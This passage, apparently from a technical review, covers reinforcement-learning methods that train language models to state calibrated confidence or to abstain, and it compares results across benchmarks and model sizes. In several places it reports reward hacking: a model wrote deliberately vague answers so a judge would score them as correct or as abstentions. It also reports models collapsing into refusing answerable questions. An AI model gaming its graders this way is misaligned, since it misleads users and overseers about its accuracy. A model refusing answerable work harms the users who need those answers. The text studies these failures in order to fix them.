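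The Brier score is an average over abstention thresholds, so rules for abstaining can also lead to the squared-error reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiayun Wu and colleagues at ByteDance and two universities, starts from the open rubric that Kalai's group proposed. The team first put a random confidence threshold in each training question and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. The model learned to abstain more, but the threshold had little effect on when it did so. It even declined questions at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. Moon's small models, which had no such training, were similarly insensitive to stated thresholds.

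The team then asked the model to state its confidence instead of giving it a threshold. In effect, they graded each output at every threshold from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and an abstention at threshold t scores 2t − 1. An answer with 70% confidence counts as an answer at thresholds below 0.7 and as an abstention from 0.7 to 1. The abstentions score 0.7 on average over a width of 0.3, which adds 0.21. A correct answer therefore scores 0.7 + 0.21 = 0.91, and a wrong one scores −0.7 + 0.21 = −0.49.

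RLCR gives the same numbers, because 1 − 0.3² is 0.91 and −0.7² is −0.49, and the equality holds at every confidence. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that averaging the rule with penalty t/(1 − t) over thresholds yields a safe reward for any non-negative weights on the thresholds, as long as the average is finite. Every safe reward is such an average, apart from constants added to the scores for right and wrong answers. A designer who knows that users will mostly need high confidence can therefore put more weight on high thresholds without creating an incentive to answer wrongly.

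### A small model against frontier models

Wu and colleagues used this reward to train the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, and asked several 2025 frontier models to state their confidence on the same problems. The last two columns below follow from the paper's reported accuracies and gains. The first gives the number of right answers per wrong one when the model answers everything. The second gives this ratio averaged over all thresholds, with the model abstaining when its confidence is below the threshold.

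| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Right per wrong, answering all | Right per wrong, over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, averaged thresholds | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.74 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

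The small model was much better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Abstaining more than doubled the small model's ratio of right to wrong answers but raised GPT-5's by only about a quarter. The paper reports these gains on a logarithmic scale, as 0.802 and 0.207, and concludes that small models can surpass frontier models at quantifying uncertainty.

That conclusion holds for improvement relative to each model's own starting point. A user would still get more right answers per wrong one from GPT-5, because it solved so many more problems. The comparison is also uneven, since the small model had been trained to state its confidence in mathematics, while the frontier models only followed a prompt. Another of the paper's measures counts a response as good if the model answers correctly or abstains when its answer would have been wrong. At a threshold of 50%, the small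 model scored 78% and GPT-5 scored 72%. But a model that would get 39.5% right can score 60.5% by never answering, so the measure favours weak models.

Calibration carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the small model answered 5.8% of the questions correctly. Training on mathematics lowered its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46, but at that accuracy, an error of 0.46 is still consistent with an average stated confidence of about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was 0.45, Grok 4's was 0.31 and GPT-5's was 0.10, so the paper's description of the result as on a par with Gemini and Grok is accurate only for Gemini. The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 is better evidence that the model had learned something general about its own limits.

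A method that takes less compute did well on mathematics. Some reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the model will receive, and this prediction can serve as a confidence estimate. On BeyondAIME, the critic from ordinary correctness-only training had a calibration error of 0.06, the lowest of any method tested. On SimpleQA its error was 0.67, so it is a poor choice for unfamiliar subjects.

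### Confidence in separate steps

Users often need to know which part of a long solution is doubtful. Wu's group had the model attach a confidence to each step, although the training data contained only final answers. The simplest way to train the step confidences using final answers is to base the reward on the product of those confidences. But if a wrong ten-step solution has 80% confidence in every step, the product is a reasonable 11% while each step still looks fairly safe. Basing the reward on the lowest step confidence instead requires the model to mark at least one step of a wrong solution as very doubtful.

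Using the lowest confidence worked better for individual steps, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.74 for multiplying the confidences. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.72. These figures depend on GPT-5's judgement of which steps were right. Multiplying gave better calibration for the solution as a whole.

In *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), the model states one confidence value for its reasoning, r, and another for its answer, q. The reward is the RLCR reward minus an extra penalty, which is proportional to (q − r)² if the answer is correct and to r² if it is wrong.

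| Model and reward | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Llama 8B, correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
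| Llama 8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

The Llama model had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. RLCR lowered its accuracy in mathematics by more than seven points, a far larger drop than Damani's group had seen on their own models. RL-ARC recovered more than half of that loss. Lee and Lee repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B, where accuracy in mathematics differed little. ECE on other subjects was 0.17 with RL-ARC, 0.22 with RLCR and 0.31 with Wu's method.

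It is less clear that the model learned to assess its reasoning. With the added penalties, a model no longer gets the highest reward by stating its actual chance of being right. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model that is 50% likely to be right gets the highest reward by stating 40%. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, so a general lowering of stated confidence would improve their calibration there even without better judgement. AUROC, which such a lowering would not change, was the same for RL-ARC and RLCR on other subjects for both models in the table, but rose slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 0.66 to 0.69.

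### Several answers with a confidence for each

A doctor with an unclear case wants a list of possible diagnoses and the probability of each. Training only for correctness discourages such lists because it rewards the model for giving the single most likely answer. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) reward a whole list. The model writes several answers in one output, each with a confidence. The reward is one point for each correct answer, minus the average squared error of the confidences. For a patient who had a fever and was coughing blood, one trained model listed tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. If a question has only one right answer, the format rules require the confidences to add up to no more than 100%, which prevents the contradictory claims that RLCR allowed.

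The group trained Qwen3-8B to list three diagnoses for each case in DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which several diagnoses may be acceptable. They compared it with an RLCR model that answered each case three times. The list model scored 0.77 for covering correct diagnoses, against 0.65 for the RLCR model, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, while a single RLCR answer was right 55% of the time. Accuracy did not fall in this way on programming problems, where the first solution was right 48% of the time, against 27%. This training is therefore better suited to uses in which someone will read the whole list.

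Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, use a model's stated confidence to decide when to settle on a diagnosis. Their system proposes one of four abdominal diseases, rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and then either orders another test or commits to the diagnosis. Training alternates between two stages, one that teaches diagnosis from correct examples and one that trains confidence with a log score. The log score alone would reward wrong diagnoses given with zero confidence, but training directly on correct diagnoses presumably counteracts this.

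### When the options and labels are known

Reinforcement learning suits open-ended answers because nobody can list every possible answer in advance, so the developer has to score the ones the model writes. When there are only a few fixed options, a model can give each one a probability directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model for a public legal office that has to send each court communication to the right unit. The model reads the document and a description of each unit, then, instead of writing text, gives every option a probability, including "none of these".

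If the office knows which unit should have received a past document, the developer can apply a scoring rule directly to the probability the model gives that unit. With the log score, a probability of 70% gives a loss of 0.36, and 90% gives 0.11. Antunes and colleagues say that this method reaches the same optimum as a calibration reward in reinforcement learning, without the random variation that comes from sampling outputs. It also rules out reward hacking, because the loss falls only when the correct unit becomes more probable, so the model cannot gain by choosing a wrong answer and giving it low confidence.

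The evidence for this model is still thin. Its makers, at the Brazilian software company Softplan, validated it on public and invented data. On real legal documents, it agreed with the language model already in use 91% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how often either was right. They leave the evaluation on real data to another paper. They also contrast their model with Jev, a general-purpose decision model from TypeSafe. TypeSafe says it trains Jev by reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but it has not published the method, so outsiders cannot compare the two training methods.

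### Untested at frontier scale

The reinforcement learning experiments used open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest current models. Among the models that Wu's group prompted but didn't train, GPT-5 and o4-mini stood out because their accuracy rose with their stated confidence. Large models can evidently acquire some of this ability, but the result doesn't show how OpenAI trained them or whether a calibration reward would improve their calibration further.

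The loss of accuracy is hard to predict for a larger model. RLCR lowered accuracy by one point or less on the HotpotQA test in Damani's experiments and by more than seven points on Lee and Lee's Llama model. Reward hacking might also change with scale. Damani and his colleagues suspect that larger models are more likely to exploit a reward for calibration alone, and the largest model in Tan's experiments had 4 billion parameters. A safe reward removes the incentive to exploit it at any model size, but only if the developer adds no other reward that restores that incentive.

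Frontier developers combine rewards when they train one model on many kinds of task, including conversations where human preferences determine the reward. The proofs cover only a single answer that a program marks right or wrong, and none of these experiments tested such a mixture of rewards. If people prefer replies that sound sure, a preference reward could push stated confidence back up.

Grading errors would also affect the confidence a model learns. If a grader wrongly rejects one in ten correct answers, a model that is right 90% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating 81% confidence. Damani's group limited this problem in mathematics by keeping only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. Many questions people ask a frontier model have no answer that a program can check so easily.

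## Training a model to abstain

After calibration training, whoever uses the model's answers still has to decide when to abstain. A developer can instead train the model to make that decision and output either an answer or "I don't know". Most recent methods use a three-valued reward, which is highest for a correct answer, lowest for a wrong one and in between for an abstention.

### How the abstention reward sets the stopping point

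Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a. By the general threshold formula, a model should then answer only when its probability p of being right satisfies

p > (1 + a) / 2

The threshold is 50% when a is 0 and 75% when a is 0.5. If a is −1, an abstention scores the same as an error, so the model never gains by abstaining. Answering can't improve the model's score if a is 1, because an abstention already scores as much as a correct answer.

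Trained models follow this rule poorly. Zhang and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B with different values of a on three sets of factual questions. With a at −1, the models answered almost everything. With a at −0.9, which corresponds to a threshold of only 5%, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly. Higher values made little further difference, though they should have lowered the share much more.

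| Abstention reward a | Threshold | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

At a = 0.5, the model should have answered only when its answer had at least a 75% chance of being right, but 38% of the answers it gave on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google searches, were wrong.

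The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), probably explains part of this. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces or discourages each response. Zhang's team sampled five responses per question. If four are wrong and one is an abstention, the abstention's advantage is 2 whether its reward a is −0.9 or 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. The exact value of a matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

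The same division can cancel a large error penalty. Once a model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, GRPO treats every penalty as if L were 1 (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*). With L = 4.5, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but training would push it to answer whenever the chance is above 50%.

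### Refusals as training examples

R-Tuning, an older approach from 2024, needs no reward. It identifies the training questions that a model cannot answer, replaces their answers with "I don't know" and trains the model to imitate the result. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which the model answered each question 256 times, and relabelled the questions it never got right. This test is lenient, because a model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, and the training would then still teach it to answer. The labels also apply to only one version of the model, so a developer has to repeat the sampling for the next.

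Imitation can also teach a model to refuse easy questions. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on NQ and then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model abstained on 87.8% of them, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 10.3%.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues used GRPO with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold for answering at 50%. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward that gave abstentions −1, the same as wrong answers. The table shows averages over four sets of questions. In half the tests, the prompt also contained documents retrieved for the question.

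| Model and training | Correct, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama, correctness only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
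| Qwen, correctness only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 47.9% | 50.1% |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 37.7% | 35.6% |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 37.6% | 14.6% |

TruthRL cut the error rate by more than half in every case. Its accuracy was between 4 points lower and 7 points higher than the untrained model's. Training the same models for correctness alone produced accuracy 6 to 10 points higher than TruthRL's, so the comparison with the untrained model understates how much accuracy TruthRL gives up. Some of the extra correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, but users would still have received them.

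### How a model comes to refuse too much

The same reward can produce different rates of abstention. Qwen2.5-7B trained with it abstained on about half of the NQ questions in Wei's and Zhang's experiments, but on 83% in Gao's. The teams' set-ups differed. For example, Zhang's team had the model reason before it answered, while Gao's did not.

Gao and colleagues trace the excess to the start of training. At that stage, most of the groups that affect how often a model abstains contain only errors and abstentions. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in these groups, so the model becomes more cautious before it has had much chance to learn better answers. When the team trained Llama with 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped.

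Che and colleagues describe a related collapse that can happen even without GRPO's division. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the rest. With an error penalty of 3, it should answer the first half and abstain on the others, which would earn 0.3 points per question. If it answers everything, it earns −0.6. But the same parameters influence its behaviour on all questions, so training may reduce its general tendency to answer. Its average reward then rises from −0.6 towards 0, and the developer sees steady improvement while the model stops answering questions it would have got right.

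Recovery from this state is slow. If the model answers with probability p, a small adjustment to the score behind that decision changes p in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. Che and colleagues prove that the same factor also weakens the penalty developers usually add for moving away from the original model, so the penalty is slow to restore the lost answers. In their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A model with 7 billion parameters recovered late in training, but this was a single run. The proof applies to simplified models and does not fully cover an ordinary language model.

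### KARL

Gao and colleagues designed KARL to avoid this trap by tying the reward to what the model currently knows. The model gives eight responses to each question. If any of them is correct, a correct answer earns 1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns 1 and an error earns −1. Training already generates these responses, so the developer doesn't have to label the questions in advance.

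Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use this reward and the other half use a reward for correctness alone, so the model improves its answers without losing the ability to abstain. In the second, all questions use the KARL reward. In the table of NQ results, "three-valued reward" refers to the team's own run of TruthRL's method.

| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: abstained | Llama: wrong | Qwen: correct | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: wrong |
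|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Correctness only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

KARL preserved much more accuracy than the three-valued reward, including on subjects outside its training data. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Llama answered 55.8% of the questions correctly before training, 57.7% after KARL, and 39.0% after the three-valued reward.

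Whether KARL is better overall depends on how heavily errors are penalized. At L = 1, it beats the three-valued reward on Llama (26.0 points per 100 questions against 23.4) but loses on Qwen (2.1 against 6.8). At L = 3, it loses on both. This follows from its reward, which allows a lot of guessing. When the other seven responses to a question are all answers, an eighth answer has a higher expected reward than an abstention if it is more than about 20% likely to be right.

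The mixture in the first stage also matters. When the team used only the correctness reward there, Llama lost the ability to abstain and never recovered it, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. When they skipped the correctness reward, accuracy fell to 36.0%. When they trained the model on easy questions, which the original model already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of the test.

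### Vague answers that escape the penalty

A program has to sort every response into correct, wrong or abstained before it can assign a reward. Gao's team found that if a judge model made all three decisions, the trained model learned to write ambiguous responses, such as "It may have been 1962, though I can't be certain." The judge may count this response as correct if 1962 is right and as an abstention if it is wrong, so the model can get the reward for a correct answer without risking the penalty for a wrong one.

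They fixed this by searching each response for phrases such as "I don't know" before the judge saw it. Any response containing one counted as an abstention, and the judge graded only the others for correctness. A model that adds "I don't know" to a guess therefore can't earn a point for it. In Moon's test, a similar phrase rule agreed with human labels less often than a judge model did, so the more accurate grader isn't necessarily the better one to train against. As another precaution, Zhang and colleagues used different judge models for training and testing.

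### Questions without an answer

These experiments mostly used questions that have a known answer. A model should also abstain when no answer would be right, and Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, built a benchmark of 20 datasets to test this. It covers six situations:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the user's intention is unclear;
- the question lacks necessary context;
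- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer depends on a subjective judgement;
- the model's information may be out of date.

The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

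Ravikumar cites a 24% average decline in abstention after reasoning training, a figure that comes from this benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that reasoning training weakened abstention even in mathematics and science, which the training covers. The models may detect that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

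Newer results suggest that the instructions matter as much as the training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model standard training in mathematics, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. When the prompt invited the model to abstain, training lowered its F1 on AbstentionBench from 70.2 to 64.7. Without that invitation, training raised F1 from 54.2 to 60.8, so a developer who tested only one kind of prompt would have misjudged the effect of training under the other.

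The same team improved both skills without rewarding abstention. Before the standard training, they used about 70,000 pairs of solutions to teach the model to judge which solution had the more trustworthy reasoning. Compared with standard training alone, this added 5.6 points of F1 and 2.2 points of accuracy in mathematics.

Some reasons to abstain are also much harder for models to detect than others. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to abstain if the supplied passages were insufficient. The models answered at most 3% of the time when the passages lacked the answer, but 41.6% of the time when he edited a passage to support a false answer. Of the answers given after this edit, 63% repeated the planted error. Setiawan did not train the models, so the result doesn't show whether rewards like TruthRL's would help.

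### TIAR

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, trained models to abstain and tested them on AbstentionBench. They started from TruthRL's rewards and, for each question, calculated p̂, the share of attempted answers that were correct. After GRPO computed the advantages, they added 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention. This raises an abstention's advantage by 0.67 if one of six attempts is right and lowers it by 0.67 if five of six are right.

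The team first added this adjustment to the reward. On hard questions, this raised the group's average reward, which weakened the reinforcement of the rare correct answers. Accuracy fell by 0.76 points, while F1 rose by only 0.15. Adding the adjustment after computing the advantages leaves the signal for correct and wrong answers unchanged.

Pan and colleagues present their method as a replacement for TruthRL's fixed threshold of 50%, but the threshold stays the same because their term is zero when p̂ is 50%. The method instead changes how strongly training pushes the model towards abstaining below that threshold and towards answering above it.

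The measured benefit is small. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR had a higher F1 than the unadjusted reward on 17 of the benchmark's 31 subsets. A method with no real advantage would do at least that well about 36% of the time. Average accuracy was almost the same (72.6% against 72.7%). According to the abstract, TIAR had the best F1 in five of the six situations, but in the main results it ranked first in only one for Llama and two for Qwen3-8B. The team trained on just 656 questions and ran each version once. In another test, multiplying the added term by 0.3 made both F1 and accuracy collapse, which suggests that single runs of this training are unstable.

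### Comparing methods at the same coverage

A model can lower its error rate by withholding answers at random, so a lower error rate alone doesn't show that it abstains on the right questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared methods at equal coverage. They trained three models for abstention and noted how many questions each answered. They also trained the same models only for accuracy, had them answer everything, and withheld the least confident answers until the same number remained. They call this second approach TAPS, for "train for accuracy, then post-hoc select".

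The table shows the share of remaining answers that were wrong, averaged over three models and three sets of questions. Confidence came from a probe on the model's internal activations. UCPO is a 2026 method that, like TIAR, adjusts the advantage of abstaining.

| Coverage taken from | Abstention training | Original model, then probe | Accuracy training, then probe (TAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
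| TruthRL, a = −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, a = 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, a = 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A probe on the original model beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but TruthRL beat the probe by about four points. To find out why, the team separated two ways training can reduce errors, by teaching the model to withhold wrong answers and by teaching it to correct them. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong and then withholds 40 answers, 34 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors among 60 answers, or 27%. If training also corrects three of those errors, 13 are left, or 22%.

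Measured this way, TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at choosing which answers to withhold. The original model's answers were wrong on 84.3% of the questions where TruthRL abstained, and on about 85% of those where semantic entropy withheld an answer. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, because its training corrected more answers than it made wrong. Ordinary accuracy training also improves answers, which is why TAPS caught up.

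TAPS had fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its average lead of 1.5 points came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model in the test, and it was 0.3 points worse on the other two models. Zhang and colleagues did not test KARL or TIAR, and none of their models had more than about 8 billion parameters. Their evidence supports a threshold as a strong alternative to trained abstention, but it doesn't show that a threshold is always more accurate.

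### Serving users with different thresholds

The clearest advantage of setting the threshold later is that the operator can change it at any time. With TAPS, the same model can answer most questions for a quiz app and only its surest ones for a pharmacy. A developer using TruthRL would have to train a separate model for each customer, and those models might still answer similar shares of questions. Across the three values of a in the table above, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Stating a threshold in the prompt is not a reliable substitute, since Wu's team found that it had little effect on when a model abstained, even after training with such prompts.

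Trained abstention is simpler to deliver than a confidence threshold applied after the model answers. It takes one model call and no extra software, and it works for customers who receive only text. A threshold requires a confidence estimate, and estimating confidence with semantic entropy took ten extra samples per question in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Trained abstention may also work better for questions with false premises or missing context. The tests used only factual questions with known answers, so they don't show whether a threshold would catch these cases.

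A developer can also combine the two approaches. When Zhang's team added a probe to a TruthRL model, the probe could withhold more answers but could not recover those the model had already declined to give. On NQ and PopQA, the combination sometimes made fewer errors than TAPS when both answered few questions, but TAPS did better as the share of questions answered approached that of the TruthRL model alone. The combination might therefore suit a product whose users all need high confidence, but not one that must also serve people who would prefer a guess.

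## Whether larger models are better calibrated

If calibration and abstention improved automatically with size, developers would have little need to train models for them. Suppose a small model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and a larger one answers 60 correctly. Both attempt every question and state 90% confidence each time. The larger model's expected calibration error (ECE) is half as large, at 0.30 instead of 0.60. But its confidence is the same for every answer, so it still doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Its hallucination rate, measured as the share of questions not answered correctly where the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, is also still 100%. Knowledge, calibration and abstention can therefore change separately as models grow, and the evidence on each is different.

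The evidence is clearest on knowledge. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the computer game Minecraft. Among the 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, size and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean every larger model was more accurate than every smaller one. Jackson's group had earlier found the same tendency in a test of professional and academic facts.

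### Calibration in pretrained models

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know* (2020) reported that in two related families of language models with up to 11 billion parameters, the larger versions were usually both more accurate and better calibrated. Among image classifiers, larger models had been worse calibrated than small ones. The paper's explanation for the difference is that language models have far more training data than those classifiers had, so a bigger network can use its capacity to model text and store facts.

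*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports a cleaner comparison, run at Anthropic. The four models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters and shared one training set-up. The team used multiple-choice questions and compared the probability each model gave to each lettered option with how often such options were right. Calibration improved with size in almost every case.

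The larger models were also better at judging their own answers. Each model wrote an answer and then gave the probability that it was true. Keeping only the answers rated above 50% raised accuracy, and the gain grew with model size. But models of every size had more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones when a large model had written them than when a small one had.

These results depended on question format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model seemed biased against choosing it.

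Later work suggests that size matters less than the 2022 results implied. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured calibration over the meanings of their answers instead of lettered options. Among pretrained models, this calibration did not depend significantly on size, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. The two findings are compatible because a multiple-choice test requires a model to connect letters with options, which a small model might do badly even if its own answers are well calibrated. Calibration in Kadavath's experiments improved when the prompt included example questions with answers, which fits this explanation.

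### Calibration after instruction tuning

Few people use a pretrained model before developers have trained it further on instructions and good replies, a step called instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after this step. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. Formatting the questions as a chat added another 2.7 points of ECE. Each model stayed the same size, so the loss of calibration came from training and format.

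Kadavath's group found that models trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. This flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order. With two options, for example, it turns 99% and 1% into about 86% and 14%.

Larger models are better calibrated when they state their confidence in words or figures, but for a less encouraging reason. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that ECE fell as models grew within each family it tested, while median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% at every size. Calibration improved only because the larger models' accuracy rose towards a nearly fixed level of confidence, as in the example of the two models that always state 90%.

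Calibration of this kind disappears when the questions get harder. Qwen2.5-7B needed almost no correction on ARC, a set of school science questions, where the best temperature was 0.97. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same model needed a temperature of 8.94. A buyer who saw only the ARC result would wrongly conclude that the model was well calibrated in general.

Comparing models on questions where they do equally well removes the effect of accuracy. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared three models of 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters on the 1,436 exam questions where all three gave the same answer, so each got 54.3% right. The Brier score got worse with each step up in size. But there was only one model at each size, so any other difference between the three could have produced that order.

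### Why early models stopped avoiding questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) is the best-known evidence that models get worse at abstaining as they grow. The study covered 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models did addition, anagram and text-conversion tasks and answered questions about geography and science. The team sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

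As models gained size, data and instruction tuning, they gave more correct replies but avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 almost never avoided one. Later models gave plausible but wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models had avoided. Models also did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, so users could not count on getting either a right answer or a refusal at any level of difficulty.

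To separate the effect of size from that of later training, the team compared nine LLaMA and BLOOM models with instruction-tuned versions built on the same pretraining. At the same size, the instruction-tuned versions avoided answering much less often and gave wrong answers much more often. Among models without instruction tuning, wrong replies also became considerably more common as training compute increased. Their share of all replies that weren't correct rose considerably too. This share equals the hallucination rate when a test has no category for partly right answers.

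That last trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because "avoidant" included any output that nobody could interpret as an answer, and early models produced a lot of it. A small model might respond to 100 additions with 80 irrelevant continuations, 15 wrong sums and 5 right ones. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong sums among all responses that aren't right, is 16% (15 of 95). If a larger model produces 20 irrelevant continuations, 40 wrong sums and 40 right ones, its rate is 67% (40 of 60). The larger model has learned to attempt additions, but neither model's outputs include any admissions of ignorance. Zhou and colleagues did find that instructed models replaced such outputs with real admissions of ignorance, but not consistently enough to offset the general drop in avoidance.

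They also doubt that growth must have this effect. Developers wanted high benchmark scores and models that looked diligent, and human feedback had usually penalised hedging. Results from newer models support their doubt. OpenAI reported, for example, that GPT-5-thinking-mini left 52% of SimpleQA unanswered. The 2024 study excluded models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning, so its findings describe an early period of development rather than a law of scaling.

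### Size and abstention in newer models

Jackson and colleagues found a link between size and accuracy among open-weight models, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Parameter count alone could not predict net score either. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a higher net score than some models of similar or larger size.

Llama 3.1 405B was one of the largest models in that comparison, and many general evaluations ranked it below newer ones. At the test's launch in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 51% for it, among the lowest of any model, which gave it a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models. The most accurate open models were also very large. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which the company sells as a small model, had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus.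 Opus still had the higher net score because it answered 36% of the questions correctly and Haiku only 16%.

The current version of the test still plots accuracy, hallucination rate and net score against total parameters only for open-weight models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the two lowest hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, closed models of undisclosed size, so these results don't help show whether larger models are better calibrated.

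Thakur's group tested abstention more directly, with 300 questions about things that the game's developers had added after both the models' training and the date of the reference passages. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour gives, and the right answer was 4. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages didn't contain the answer, which counted as a correct abstention. Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and that it would give 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no passages, gave a made-up figure of 8.

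When the models had passages to consult, correct abstention had a rank correlation of −0.24 with size, which was not statistically significant. A sample of 20 models would reveal only a correlation stronger than about 0.45, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. Other factors had large effects:

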